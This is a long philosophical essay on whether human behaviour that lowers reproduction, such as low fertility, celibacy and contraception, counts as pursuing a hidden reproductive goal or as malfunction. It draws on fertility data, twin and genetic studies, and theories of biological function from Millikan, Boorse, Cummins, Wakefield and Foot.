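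Turner and Pope did not claim that people get their values entirely from their upbringing, which is the view Miller's evidence counts against. Pope answered that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values, and that the theory was about how genes have their effect. For instance, people who differ genetically in how much they enjoy new experiences might develop different attitudes to tradition without inheriting an opinion about it.

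Miller also points out that genetic differences affect the structure and connections of the whole cortex, not only the regions that Byrnes calls steering. Byrnes accepts that genes determine the cortex's large-scale layout, and compares this to an engineer deciding how the layers of an artificial network connect before training sets the weights. Heritable differences in large-scale wiring are consistent with that view, but they would also be consistent with a cortex that inherits much more detail, so twin studies alone are not enough to determine which is correct.

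The heritability of many traits rises with age. Miller cites reviews that put the heritability of intelligence at about 20 per cent in infancy and about 80 per cent in adulthood. He thinks this conflicts with a theory in which genes set up a few rewards before birth and experience determines the rest. Byrnes replies that inherited rewards themselves change as people mature, most obviously at puberty, and that people need time to find the ways of living that suit them. For example, a sheltered child with an inherited leaning toward authoritarian politics might not hear the relevant arguments until she grew up. Byrnes says he does not yet know what kind of inherited reward could produce such a leaning.

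## Flexible life plans and the choice to have few children

Byrnes's reply assumes that people try out different ways of living and compare them. A life plan is a person's ranking of what they want to do or bring about, which they can reflect on and revise. The ranking is usually incomplete. A woman may know that her daughter matters more to her than her career, but not know whether her career matters more than living near her parents until a job abroad comes up. Many people's plans leave them with few children or none. Whether this is evidence against an inherited goal of reproduction depends on what kind of flexibility produces such plans.

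### Four kinds of flexibility

Someone can change how she pursues a goal without changing the goal itself, as when a student rejected by one medical school applies to another. Behaviour can also vary with circumstances through a conditional strategy. In some dung beetles, males that ate well as larvae grow horns and fight for females, while males that ate poorly stay small and hornless and sneak past the fighters. Both kinds of male follow the same inherited rule. Ovulation in women follows a comparable rule, often stopping when a woman eats too little.

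A person's ends can change too. A child whose father takes her to a chess club may come to love chess, which she could not have done where nobody played it. At thirty she may notice that she plays mostly for her father's approval, and decide to spend the time with her friends instead. She came to value chess through learning and culture, and revised that end by reflection.

People could have a hidden goal of reproducing however flexible they are about how to pursue it, and a conditional strategy might serve that goal very well. A hidden goal is harder to reconcile with goals that people learn or revise, because those goals can come to matter more to them than having children.

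Ernst Mayr, the biologist who wrote about the warbler, distinguished closed from open behavioural programs in a 1974 article. In a closed program, inherited instructions settle the behaviour almost completely. An open program leaves gaps that experience fills, though it may restrict what can fill them. Mayr expected open programs mainly in animals with long parental care, whose young have time to learn. He expected courtship to be mostly closed, because mating with the wrong species is such a serious mistake. One of his examples was the cowbird, which is raised by other species but still joins its own. Later experiments suggest that young cowbirds respond to a particular chattering call from the start and learn other features of their species afterwards, so even this program has some gaps.

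Mayr's distinction is about where the information behind a behaviour comes from. It doesn't settle whether experience supplies only the means or also the ends. A rat that learns which lever brings food has an open program for getting food, but its appetite is inherited, whereas the girl at the chess club has acquired a new goal.

### How many children people have and want

Statisticians usually report the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if one year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing years. *Births* (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026) gives provisional American rates for 2025 in eight five-year age groups. The rates add up to 314.8 births per 1,000 women per year. Since a woman spends five years in each group, the total fertility rate is 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or about 1.57 each. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself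 without immigration.

Other rich countries have lower fertility rates. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, puts the EU's at 1.34 in 2024. South Korea's was 0.80 in 2025, up 0.05 from the year before, according to The Korea Times (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) estimates the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, Aris (2026) describes a newer paper by two economists that puts the world rate below replacement already.

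These rates can make families look smaller than they are. If many women postpone their first child from 25 to 30, births fall for some years even if each woman ends up with as many children as before. In France, INSEE, the national statistics office, found that women born up to 1985 were having children later than earlier generations but still had at least two on average by age 50. It expects women born later to have smaller families.

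People also have fewer children than they want. INED's *People in France want fewer children* reports that French women born in the 1970s had on average 0.5 fewer children than they had hoped for at ages 25 to 34. UNFPA's *Fertility fallacy* describes a survey of some 14,000 people in 14 countries, in which about one in five said they would not be able to have as many children as they wanted. Most of these expected to have fewer or none. Economic barriers were the most common reason, at 39 per cent according to UN News (2025).

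Low fertility is therefore only partly a choice, but it can be a choice even for people who lack money. A couple in Lyon who say they cannot afford a third child could almost certainly keep one alive. They usually mean that they couldn't also give each child a bedroom, pay university fees and keep two careers, and they rank these above having another baby.

The number of children people say they want has also fallen. INED found that in 2024 French women aged 18 to 24 wanted 1.9 children on average, and that the number people considered ideal for a family had dropped from 2.7 in 1998 to 2.3. The share of French people who want no children rose from 6 per cent in an earlier survey to 12 per cent in 2024, according to slides from COR (2026), the official pensions advisory council. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 47 per cent of childless Americans under 50 said they were unlikely ever to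 have children, and 57 per cent of that group said a major reason was that they simply didn't want them.

### Celibate vocations and sperm donors

Some people give up both sex and children to pursue another goal. The Catholic Church has about 400,000 priests, most of whom have promised celibacy, and nearly 600,000 nuns and religious sisters. Yet celibacy may help some families spread their genes. Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues studied villages in western China where Tibetan families often sent a young son to a monastery. They reported in 2022 that men with a monk for a brother were wealthier and had more children than men whose brothers were not monks, presumably because fewer brothers competed for the family's property.

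Parents are equally related to the children of all their sons. Sending one son away therefore increases their inclusive fitness if his brothers have more than one extra child for each child he forgoes. The monk is only half as closely related to a nephew as he would be to a child of his own, so his own inclusive fitness increases only if they have more than two. In a mathematical model, celibacy could spread much more easily if parents made the decision. This is a plausible account of a custom in which parents choose for a small boy, but it does little to explain why a woman would enter a convent at twenty-five against her parents' wishes when her only brother plans to have one child.

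Tooby and Cosmides pointed out that sperm donors have to be paid, which is evidence of a different kind. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to a book about artificial intelligence, states that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in donor clinics. It offers no data, but the exceptions are unusual enough to make the news. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer to stop donating sperm after he had fathered at least 550 children.

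The number of donors is only a rough guide to how many men would like to donate. Clinics reject most applicants, often because their sperm does not survive freezing well, and British rules let each donor help at most ten families. Even so, few men seem to look for ways around these limits. Women's reluctance to donate eggs is weaker evidence, because egg donation requires hormone injections and a minor operation.

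### The reply that small families are a strategy

Some evolutionary researchers reply that having few children can be a good way to have many descendants. Suppose a couple could raise six children who could each support two of their own, giving the couple 12 grandchildren. If the same money and attention went to three children, and each could support five, the couple would have 15 grandchildren. An inherited rule that led people to have fewer children under such conditions would spread.

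Parents in some places do seem to adjust in this way. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* reports that among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, mothers in areas with more predators carry their children for longer and so have the next child later. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why modern economies might make each child more expensive to raise. Children no longer work to cover their upkeep, relatives live too far away to help, and skilled jobs require years of education. Spending a lot on each child is also less risky now that few die from causes their parents can't control.

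Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence of the trade-off in church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional child added less to the mother's long-run reproduction, because a smaller share of the children in large families survived to have their own. They did not find the same diminishing returns among families that owned land. This is a problem for the theory as an explanation of modern fertility, because most people in rich countries are more like the landowners, with enough food and very little risk of losing a child.

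Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the theory directly in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They traced 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and all their registered descendants up to 2009. If small families are an advantage in the long run, people with a moderate number of children should have ended up with the most descendants.

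Some of the descendants were still young, so the researchers estimated how many more children each would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person and added up the results. Suppose a woman born in 1920 has children who are too old to have more, four grandchildren who can each expect another 1.5 children, and two great-grandchildren who can each expect 2. Her score is (4 × 0.25 × 1.5) + (2 × 0.125 × 2) = 2.

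Small families helped children get on in life. People who grew up in families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower than those from families of one or two (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). They were also much less likely to go to university and had lower incomes as adults. The advantage of a small family was greatest for children of well-off parents, and some of it lasted for three generations.

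People from small families were no more likely to have children and grandchildren of their own, and those from families of seven or more had slightly higher descendant scores, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among the 13,672 people studied, the score rose in an almost straight line with the number of children they had, even in the largest families, although the average person had only 1.7 children. The score correlated at 0.84 with the number of children and at 0.97 with the number of grandchildren.

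Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because anyone without children necessarily scores zero. The straight line is better evidence, but the study was observational. Couples who had six children may have been healthier, or had more help from relatives, than couples who had two, and the smaller families might have done badly with four more. Goodman and colleagues compared people from richer and poorer backgrounds separately and found no best intermediate number in either group, which removes part of this problem. But they studied only one cohort, in a country with an unusually generous welfare state, and did not count help given to nieces and nephews.

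The results do not settle whether an inherited conditional strategy is at work. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed that people evolved to pursue wealth and status and to balance them against having children, because wealth and status used to help children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, so the same inherited tendency may lead them to stop at two children. If so, evolved mechanisms would be producing low fertility in response to new circumstances, without increasing the number of descendants in the long run. Another hypothesis, which *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* calls "adaptive lag", is that selection never shaped minds to choose the best family size, because before modern contraception sex reliably led to children.

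### Whether a hidden rule predicts anything

A defender of Dunbar's inner rule of maximising offspring could still explain almost any result. They could say that a couple with eight children are following the rule, a couple with two are investing in quality, a childless woman is helping her sister's children, and a monk is enriching his brothers. If the rule allows all of these whatever the numbers turn out to be, it gives no reason to expect one family size over another. Symons complained of explanations like these, which researchers devise after the fact to show that some behaviour is more adaptive than it looks.

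One version of the claim is empty, but the more specific versions make predictions that researchers can check.

| Version | Prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small families maximise descendants in the long run | A moderate number of children leads to the most descendants | In Uppsala, more children led to more descendants, with no levelling off |
| People turn extra resources into extra children | Richer people have larger families | Often true in small-scale societies, often false in market economies |
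| People take cheap opportunities to have descendants | Many men are eager to donate sperm | Few seem to be |
| Childless people make up for it through relatives | Their siblings have many extra children | Typical families are too small for this to be common |

The second row draws on *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, which reports that the link between wealth and family size is often positive in traditional societies but frequently weak or negative where people depend on markets. The last row follows from Hamilton's rule, under which a woman who forgoes having two children to help her sister have more would need to add more than four children to her sister's family. In a country where women average 1.57 children, very few have more than four in total.

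Symons's observation about ordinary couples makes it hard to believe that people are trying to maximise their descendants but are mistaken about how to do it. Most people know that they could have many more children, because they can see that others with similar incomes do. They choose not to, and few would change their minds if they saw the Swedish figures.

If the claim allows for any family size, it predicts nothing, and if it predicts that people will have about as many descendants as they can, low fertility is strong evidence against it. A defender could instead claim only that people inherit some motives that favour having children, which they weigh against other motives. This is much more believable, but it no longer makes reproduction the goal that a person's other goals serve.

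### How strong the wish for children is

Most people still want children. The French slides show that even as more people want none, two children has become a more popular ideal, partly because fewer people want three or more. Couples spend years and large sums on fertility treatment, and many grieve when it fails.

Some parts of this wish are probably inherited. Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce features such as round cheeks and large eyes, then showed them to 16 women who had never had children. They reported in 2009 that the more babyish faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. The psychologists Gary and Sandra Brase asked people about "baby fever", a sudden strong longing for a baby. Both men and women reported it, women more strongly. It tended to go with pleasant experiences of babies,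 and unpleasant ones seemed to weaken it.

These findings fit the route Byrnes's account suggests, in which an inherited liking for babies leads to a learned wish for one. They don't show that people inherit an idea of having a child. Even for the liking, a small brain-scanning study is limited evidence, since reward regions also respond to many things people have learned to enjoy. People's willingness to adopt suggests that many of them want to raise a child whether or not the child is genetically theirs, though others go through repeated fertility treatment to have one who is.

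Family size is also partly heritable. In 2015 Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated from the DNA of several thousand British and Dutch women that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children they had. The genes involved might affect biological fertility, how early people form couples, or how long they stay in education, rather than the wish for children.

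Selection can change family size even when heritability is low. Suppose half the people have one child and half have three, for an average of two. Three quarters of the next generation come from the larger families, so the average child has parents with 2.5 children, 0.5 above average. With a heritability of 0.1, the next generation would have 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 more children each, if nothing else changed. By comparison, INED reports that French women under 30 intended to have 0.6 fewer children on average in 2024 than in 2005. Cultural and economic change can easily outweigh selection over a few decades, but the genetic effects could add up if they persisted for many generations. Now that people can have sex without having children, selection may also favour a direct wish for children more than it used to.

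### Rebelling against the genes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote that humans alone can rebel against their genes, and also against memes, his word for ideas and habits that spread by imitation. Contraception became his standard example. The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), where he compared genes to engineers who send a vehicle to Mars. Radio signals take minutes to arrive, so the engineers cannot steer the vehicle around each rock and must give it general aims and some ability to solve problems itself. Genes likewise build brains that must deal with events long after the genes have had their effect. A brain with general aims such as pleasure or status may pursue them in ways that don't spread its genes.

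Stanovich thought that people can go further by evaluating their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish she did not want one. If she acts on that wish, she changes her ends, whereas a rat that finds a better lever changes only its means.

"Rebellion" is a misleading word for some of these choices. A couple who use contraception satisfy their desires for sex and for each other's company without resisting any inherited urge, because humans did not evolve an urge for sex to result in a baby. A celibate priest or a hunger striker does have to resist inherited drives. The couple depart only from the function for which sexual desire evolved, and neither they nor the priest are disobeying their DNA, because it does not contain commands.

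It is harder to explain where the priest gets the ends for which he resists. He cannot evaluate his desires from outside all of them. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* observes that people use their current preferences to decide what they would prefer to become. A man decides to be less jealous because he already cares about his wife or about being fair. Stanovich used the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others.

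Some of those planks are inherited, in the sense that affection, sympathy and the wish for approval probably depend on inherited rewards. Others come from culture, and Stanovich warned that these deserve suspicion too. An idea can spread because it leads people to pass it on, even if it harms them. Someone who gives up a family for a cult has not become free by replacing one set of influences with another.

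If the priest's sympathy for the poor developed from an inherited tendency to respond to a child's distress, that partly explains how he came to have it, but it doesn't make his sympathy a disguised concern for his descendants. In the same way, someone who has come to love walking down the street to the bakery doesn't value the walk only as a way to get sugar. The supplement gives a similar example of people who drive the same route to the shops a hundred times and miss it when they move away. They valued the drive only for the groceries at first, and later partly for itself.

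Reflection can also extend a concern to people it did not cover before. The supplement mentions people who had not cared about slavery because the enslaved were strangers to them, but who came to think it mattered. Sympathy, argument and stories may all have contributed, and the outcome was not fixed in advance. Some people trace their whole outlook to a thought they had at about six, and doubt they would have had it on another day.

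Dawkins and Stanovich are therefore right that people can adopt goals that conflict with the spread of their genes, and keep them after reflection. Their position is weaker if "rebellion" implies a rational self that owes nothing to inheritance. Lange observes that the ability to think probably evolved because it helped people reproduce on the whole, and that the same ability lets them decide not to. Someone who decides not to reproduce is using inherited abilities and feelings to follow a plan that her ancestors did not have to foresee.

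## When behaviour that lowers reproduction counts as malfunction

Someone might accept that a woman who decides to have no children is using inherited abilities, and still insist that something in her is malfunctioning. Whether that is right depends on what gives a part of a body or mind its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. If it went silent but pumped as well as ever, its owner would be fine, so its function is to pump, not to thump. Philosophers explain this difference in three main ways, and their theories disagree about some of the cases that come up in arguments about human goals.

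### Three theories of function

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected effects theory, in which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same kind did that led selection to keep them. The heart's function is to pump blood because ancestral animals whose hearts pumped better left more young. The noise their hearts made had no such effect. A part malfunctions when a defect leaves it unable to perform its function, so failing to produce the effect is not enough. Millikan pointed out that almost every sperm fails to fertilise an egg, although that is its function. Most of these sperm have no defect, but one without a tail is malfunctioning.

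What a part does also leads to further effects, so when one of those effects fails to occur, it is easy to blame the wrong part. In 1995, Neander gave the example of a mutation that alters an antelope's haemoglobin so that its blood takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then graze on higher ground, where it eats better and leaves more young. Selection favours the mutation because of all these effects, but if the antelope breaks a leg and cannot climb, nothing is wrong with its blood. Neander concluded that a part malfunctions only if it fails at its own most immediate contribution. By the same reasoning, sexual desire does not malfunction just because sex produces no child, since its immediate contribution is to make people want sex.

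Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, takes a part's function to be its typical contribution to survival and reproduction in the species as it is now, regardless of its history. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, defines a condition as pathological if some part's ability to function is statistically subnormal for the person's species, sex and age. For example, kidneys that filter 75 millilitres of fluid a minute are about average for someone over 70 but below the usual rate of around 115 for a 25-year-old. Boorse accepts that the exact cut-off for "subnormal" is a convention.

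This theory has trouble with common faults. Tooth decay is widespread and still plainly a fault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* notes. Boorse covers some of these cases with a separate clause for functions limited by the environment. The selected effects theory has no problem with common faults, but it makes functions depend on facts about past selection that doctors rarely know and that William Harvey didn't need when he worked out in 1628 that the heart circulates the blood, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

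Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the larger system that contains it, whether or not selection favoured that contribution. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping. Its thumping helps doctors diagnose heart disease, so thumping can also be a function if someone wants to explain diagnosis. Critics objected that a broken part can always be described as contributing to something else, which would leave no room for malfunction. Peter Godfrey-Smith replied that a part malfunctions when it cannot do what other parts of its type do in the system. A pathologist can recognise a failed heart as a heart from its position and connections.

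### Harmful dysfunction

Doctors and psychiatrists also have to decide which malfunctions matter. Jerome Wakefield, who studies psychiatric diagnosis, argues that a condition is a disorder only if some mechanism is failing to perform the function it was selected for and this failure harms the person.

The dysfunction condition keeps people from being classed as disordered merely because others dislike their behaviour. In the nineteenth century the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. Slaveholders objected to the behaviour, but no mechanism in the people who ran away had failed.

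One objection to Wakefield's account concerns abilities that have no evolved function. Writing is too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for reading. A child with good eyesight and normal intelligence who cannot learn to read is badly off, but no reading mechanism has failed in Wakefield's sense. He can answer that some older mechanism, perhaps one for processing speech sounds, must have failed. That may well be true, but it needs evidence, and it is hard to establish why selection kept a mental mechanism.

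Boorse attacks the harm condition. Wakefield has a small red dot on his abdomen, caused by a blood vessel that grew abnormally, and he offers it as a dysfunction too harmless to be a disorder. Boorse replies that dermatology books list such dots as skin disorders, and that many serious diseases do no noticeable harm for years. Pathologists find at least some emphysema, a lung disease, in about half the population, but a health survey found that only 1.8 per cent of people had been told by a doctor that they had it. Boorse's evidence is convincing about how doctors use words, but it does not show that the red dot needs treatment.

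Most people seem to keep these questions partly separate too. In *Health, Disease, and the Medicalization of Low Sexual Desire*, Varga, Latham and Stegenga (2025) asked people about descriptions of someone with little interest in sex. The cause of the condition affected whether people called it a disorder, while how the person described felt about it affected whether they thought it was something for medicine to treat.

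### Why there is no track to leave

Turke, the anthropologist who defended counting people's children, described behaviour that lowers reproduction in new environments as potentially "off track". Symons thought this was misleading. One can reasonably call a six-fingered hand off track, he wrote, because human development normally produces five fingers. But the human design does not include maximising fitness in the way it includes five fingers. People have mechanisms for seeing, eating, choosing partners and caring for children, but no further mechanism for maximising their total number of descendants, so having no children is not in itself a departure from the design.

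Symons noted one exception. If a designer had made people and wanted them to maximise their fitness, they could fall short of that standard. Someone who believes that God commanded people to be fruitful and multiply has such a standard, but it comes from the command, not from DNA.

The argument depends on the earlier case against a general fitness maximiser. If Dunbar's "deep structure rule" existed in the brain, it could break, and it might have broken in some childless people. A defender who gave up the rule could appeal instead to Okasha's idea that an organism's traits work together toward reproduction. Childlessness would still not in itself be a malfunction, because each trait has its own job, and all of them can do their jobs in a person who has no children.

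### Telling malfunction from its neighbours

An animal can do badly even though no part of it is broken. In *Biological Criteria of Disease* (2017), Matthewson and Griffiths describe four ways an organism can go wrong, of which only the first is a malfunction in the selected effects sense. A mechanism may be broken. It may be working as designed, but in conditions it was not designed for. The environment may be harsh even though it is normal for the species. Or the animal may have developed in response to a misleading cue, as when a fetus that gets little food develops a body suited to scarcity and then grows up with plenty.

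Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Mistakes*, consider a polar bear moved to a desert, where it overheats because its fur and fat still keep in heat. They say the bear malfunctions in the sense that it cannot stay healthy there, but not in the sense of departing from how polar bears are built. If it recovered after being returned to the Arctic, that would show that its mechanisms were sound and the problem was a mismatch with the desert. A bear that had lost its fur to disease would do badly in the Arctic too.

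In Oderberg and colleagues' terms, a fish that swallows a baited hook makes a mistake because its own action threatens its survival, whereas an animal killed by a meteorite makes no mistake. But the fish need not be malfunctioning. It would starve if it inspected every feature of its prey before striking, so it responds quickly to a few features, such as length and colour, and anglers exploit this. Hens that sit on golf balls are also healthy and have nothing that needs curing.

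| Category | What is happening | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A part cannot do its job | Restore the conditions in which the part evolved. It still fails | A polar bear that has lost its fur |
| Mismatch | A part does its job in surroundings where the result is no longer useful | Restore those conditions. The problem goes away | A healthy polar bear in a desert |
| By-product | An effect accompanies a useful trait but did not help it spread | Ask whether the trait would have spread without the effect. It would | The sound of a heartbeat |
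| Conditional strategy | One inherited rule produces different results in different circumstances | Change the cue. The result changes in a way that helped ancestors reproduce | A dung beetle that stays small and sneaks past its rivals |
| Organism-level mistake | A sound animal does something that works against it | Check that its parts are sound, then check whether the action could have succeeded with that object. It could not | A fish that takes the bait |
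| Considered choice | A person pursues an end that she endorses | Tell her what it will cost and give her time. She keeps to it, for reasons she can explain | A couple who use contraception |

These categories can overlap. A mismatch can cause a malfunction, as when a smoker's lungs stay damaged even after he moves to a different environment. Someone with severe depression may give reasons for not wanting children and stick to them, so passing the test for a considered choice does not show that every part of her mind is working. Researchers also cannot recreate the whole ancestral environment, so often the best they can do is change the one feature that seems to matter, such as the temperature around the bear.

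### Where the theories disagree

| Case | Selected effects | Boorse | Cummins | Wakefield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman taking the contraceptive pill | No malfunction | Pathological | Depends on the ability in question | No disorder |
| Celibate monk in good health | No malfunction | Normal | No malfunction | No disorder |
| Efe smoker's craving | Mismatch, unless smoking has damaged the brain | Normal, with the same exception | No malfunction, with the same exception | No disorder, with the same exception |
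| Efe smoker's damaged lungs | Malfunction | Pathological | Malfunction | Disorder |
| Same-sex attraction | Unknown | Arguably subnormal | Depends on the ability in question | No disorder unless it involves both dysfunction and harm |
| Child who cannot make leptin | Malfunction | Pathological | Malfunction | Disorder |

The pill contains hormones similar to those a woman's body makes after ovulation and during pregnancy, and her brain responds by holding back the next ovulation. On the selected effects theory, a sound mechanism is responding to a misleading signal. The case is harder for Boorse, because the pill lowers the woman's ability to conceive well below what is typical for her age. Cooper (2002) raised this as a counterexample, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Boorse would have to call the result a self-inflicted disease that does not make the woman ill.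 Even this verdict, the least favourable, applies to her ovaries and not to the couple's plan to have no children, because if they switched to condoms, her ovaries would count as normal again while the plan stayed the same.

The monk's celibacy is not a malfunction under Boorse's definition, which concerns what a part is able to do. An ability that someone chooses not to use is still an ability. The answer would be different if a tumour had stopped the monk's body making sex hormones and he had joined the monastery because he no longer felt any desire. A choice and a malfunction can look the same from outside, so a doctor would have to measure his hormones to tell which it was.

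Efe hunter-gatherers take long walks to get tobacco because they crave nicotine, which acts on receptors that evolved to respond to one of the body's own signalling chemicals. The craving is a by-product of useful machinery in an environment that now includes the drug. Researchers disagree about whether long-term drug use also damages the brain's system for learning what is worth having. Lung damage from smoking is a malfunction on all three theories. This holds even for Boorse, although about half of Efe men smoke, because he compares people with others of their species, sex and age rather than with their community.

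### Same-sex attraction

In 1973, Robert Spitzer helped persuade the American Psychiatric Association to stop classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder (Columbia Magazine, *A Shrink Walks into a Gay Tiki Bar…*). He argued that a condition has to be harmful to be a disorder, and Wakefield (2014) defends this reasoning as coherent even if homosexuality does involve a dysfunction. Boorse replies that psychiatrists must still ask whether there is a dysfunction. On his theory there might be, if some part of the mind typically directs attraction toward people one could have children with.

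On the selected effects theory, whether same-sex attraction is a malfunction depends on facts that nobody has established. It might result from a mechanism that fails to do what selection kept it for, but it could also be a by-product of gene variants that spread for other reasons, or an ordinary outcome of a mechanism that selection never made very precise. On Cummins's theory, the answer depends largely on which ability someone wants to explain. For example, a man's attraction to his husband may contribute a great deal to a lasting partnership but nothing to conceiving a child.

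Genetic research has not settled the question. In 2019 Andrea Ganna and colleagues compared the DNA of nearly half a million people and found five places where variants were reliably associated with ever having had a same-sex partner. Common variants together accounted for between 8 and 25 per cent of the variation, and could not usefully predict any one person's behaviour. Brendan Zietsch and colleagues reported in 2021 that, among people who had only had opposite-sex partners, those with more of these variants tended to have had more partners. If having more partners led to more children in the past, the variants could have spread for that reason, and same-sex attraction could be a by-product.

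In 2024 Siliang Song and Jianzhi Zhang reported that genetic variants linked to bisexual behaviour in men were also linked to having more children, while those linked to exclusively same-sex behaviour were linked to having fewer. The data came mostly from older British volunteers of European descent, some of whom grew up when sex between men was a crime. The researchers recorded what people said they had done, not whom they were attracted to. Variants that make people more willing to take risks, or to answer questions about sex frankly, could produce some of the associations. Symons's objection to counting living people's children also applies, because family sizes in modern Britain are poor evidence of what selection favoured in the distant past.

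### A damaged hunger mechanism

Like the mice described earlier, a few children inherit a mutation that stops them making the hormone leptin. They too overeat and become extremely fat, and without treatment they usually do not go through normal puberty. In 1999 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues described a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94 kilograms. After a year of leptin injections, she had lost about 16 kilograms.

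All the theories in the table lead to the same verdict on this condition, which also lowers reproduction. But the girl's brain responded correctly to the lack of leptin in her blood by producing the hunger that would have kept a starving child alive. The fault lay in her fat cells, which could not make the hormone. Someone who looked only at how much she ate might have wrongly blamed her appetite or her character.

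A hunger striker's eating is also unusual, and a long strike can leave him infertile. But his hunger mechanism is working properly, which is why the strike is so hard. If leptin injections reduced his hunger, they would make the strike easier but give him no reason to end it.

### Calling every exception a malfunction

Biologists can keep a general claim despite exceptions in a way that physicists usually cannot. If an electron does not behave as a theory predicts, physicists blame the theory, but a kidney that does not behave as predicted may itself be at fault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Similarly, a baby with six fingers on one hand does not refute the claim that people have five. Someone might try to protect the claim that reproduction is people's basic goal in the same way, by saying that anyone who lives otherwise is malfunctioning.

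Calling behaviour a malfunction is legitimate only if there is evidence of the fault apart from the behaviour it is meant to explain. A laboratory can find that the girl makes no leptin without knowing how much she eats. With a healthy couple who use contraception, the only sign of a fault is that they have no children, which is what the claim about goals failed to predict. Cartwright also inferred a fault only from behaviour that his belief failed to predict. He believed that Black people were naturally suited to slavery, and when some of them escaped, he invented a disease to explain it instead of giving up the belief.

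Calling behaviour that lowers reproduction a malfunction is also hard to square with Boorse's theory, which otherwise looks the most favourable to that claim. The theory defines malfunction by comparison with what is typical, and people in most rich countries now typically have far fewer children than they could. It cannot easily class most of the population as malfunctioning. Someone could reply that selection sets the standard instead, but they would then need to name a mechanism that selection kept because it produced large families, and show that it is broken.

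### From a part's dysfunction to a defect in the person

Saying that something is wrong with a person goes a step further than saying that one of their parts is malfunctioning. Boorse and Wakefield disagree about a version of this step. Wakefield thinks a person can have a diseased part and still be completely healthy. Boorse replies that anyone with a lung disease has a disease, and so is not perfectly healthy. He applies the same reasoning to a person with a single dead cell, and accepts that nobody is normal to a pathologist.

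On Boorse's position, the conclusion that people who live otherwise are defective is trivial, because if everyone has some pathology, having some is no criticism of anyone. Boorse says that anyone who wants a concept with practical consequences, such as disease that needs treatment or disease that excuses a crime, must add further conditions to the basic concept. Wakefield builds one such condition, harm, into the concept of disorder. Neither shows how to conclude from a dysfunction alone that a person ought to live differently.

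Boorse says that medicine classifies a missing kidney as a disorder, even when the person donated it. A woman who gives her brother a kidney deliberately reduces her body's ability to function, and most people would admire her for it.

Talk of functions encourages the step because it seems to involve an "ought". Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, explains that a part's function is what it ought to do, even when it cannot do it, and argues that nature contains standards of this kind. William James doubted this, writing in 1890 that survival enters physiology only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future", and that organs themselves are indifferent to it. But even if Bauer is right, these standards apply to parts, so a person cannot work out whether to donate a kidney from the fact that it ought to filter blood.

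Calling something a disease can protect a person from criticism. Kukla notes in *What Counts as a Disease, and Why Does It Matter?* that people have called alcoholism a disease to oppose the view that alcoholics are morally weak. Kukla also describes groups who agree about what Deafness is and what causes it, but disagree about whether it is a disease because they want the concept for different purposes.

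### Foot's natural goodness

Philippa Foot denied that her honeysuckle was trying to reach the light, but she thought that facts about a species can show that an individual is defective. She set out this view, the best defence of drawing norms from nature, in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She began with statements about how a kind of living thing lives, such as "wolves hunt in packs". This statement describes how wolves get what they need, not what most wolves do, so one lone wolf does not make it false. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is therefore defective as a wolf. So is a bee that finds nectar but does not dance to tell other bees where the nectar is.

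Foot thought that moral judgements about people have the same structure. Humans need to rely on one another, so they need promises, and someone who breaks promises for convenience is defective much as the lazy wolf is. She based these judgements on the part a trait plays in the life of the species, which biologists could describe without knowing how the trait evolved. Her theory applies to whole individuals, so it avoids the problem of inferring that a person is faulty from a faulty part, such as a kidney.

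Foot denied that choosing childlessness or celibacy is defective, even though humans, like wolves, continue as a species by having young. She did regard being unable to reproduce as a physical defect. But what is good for a human being includes more than survival and reproduction, and the demands of someone's work, for example, can give them good reason to give up family life. Acting on good reasons is itself part of the human way of life.

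Critics doubt that facts about a species can support the norms Foot wanted. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which helps them reproduce. If their way of life sets the standard, a lion that spares the cubs is defective. Foot could accept this about lions, since she did not think that being a good lion means being kind. The difficulty is greater with humans, who have waged war and deceived one another throughout recorded history. Saying that promising belongs to the human way of life but deceit does not seems to require a prior idea of which parts of that life are good. William FitzPatrick added in 2000 that if biology gives traits a purpose, that purpose is to spread genes, which can conflict with the organism's welfare.

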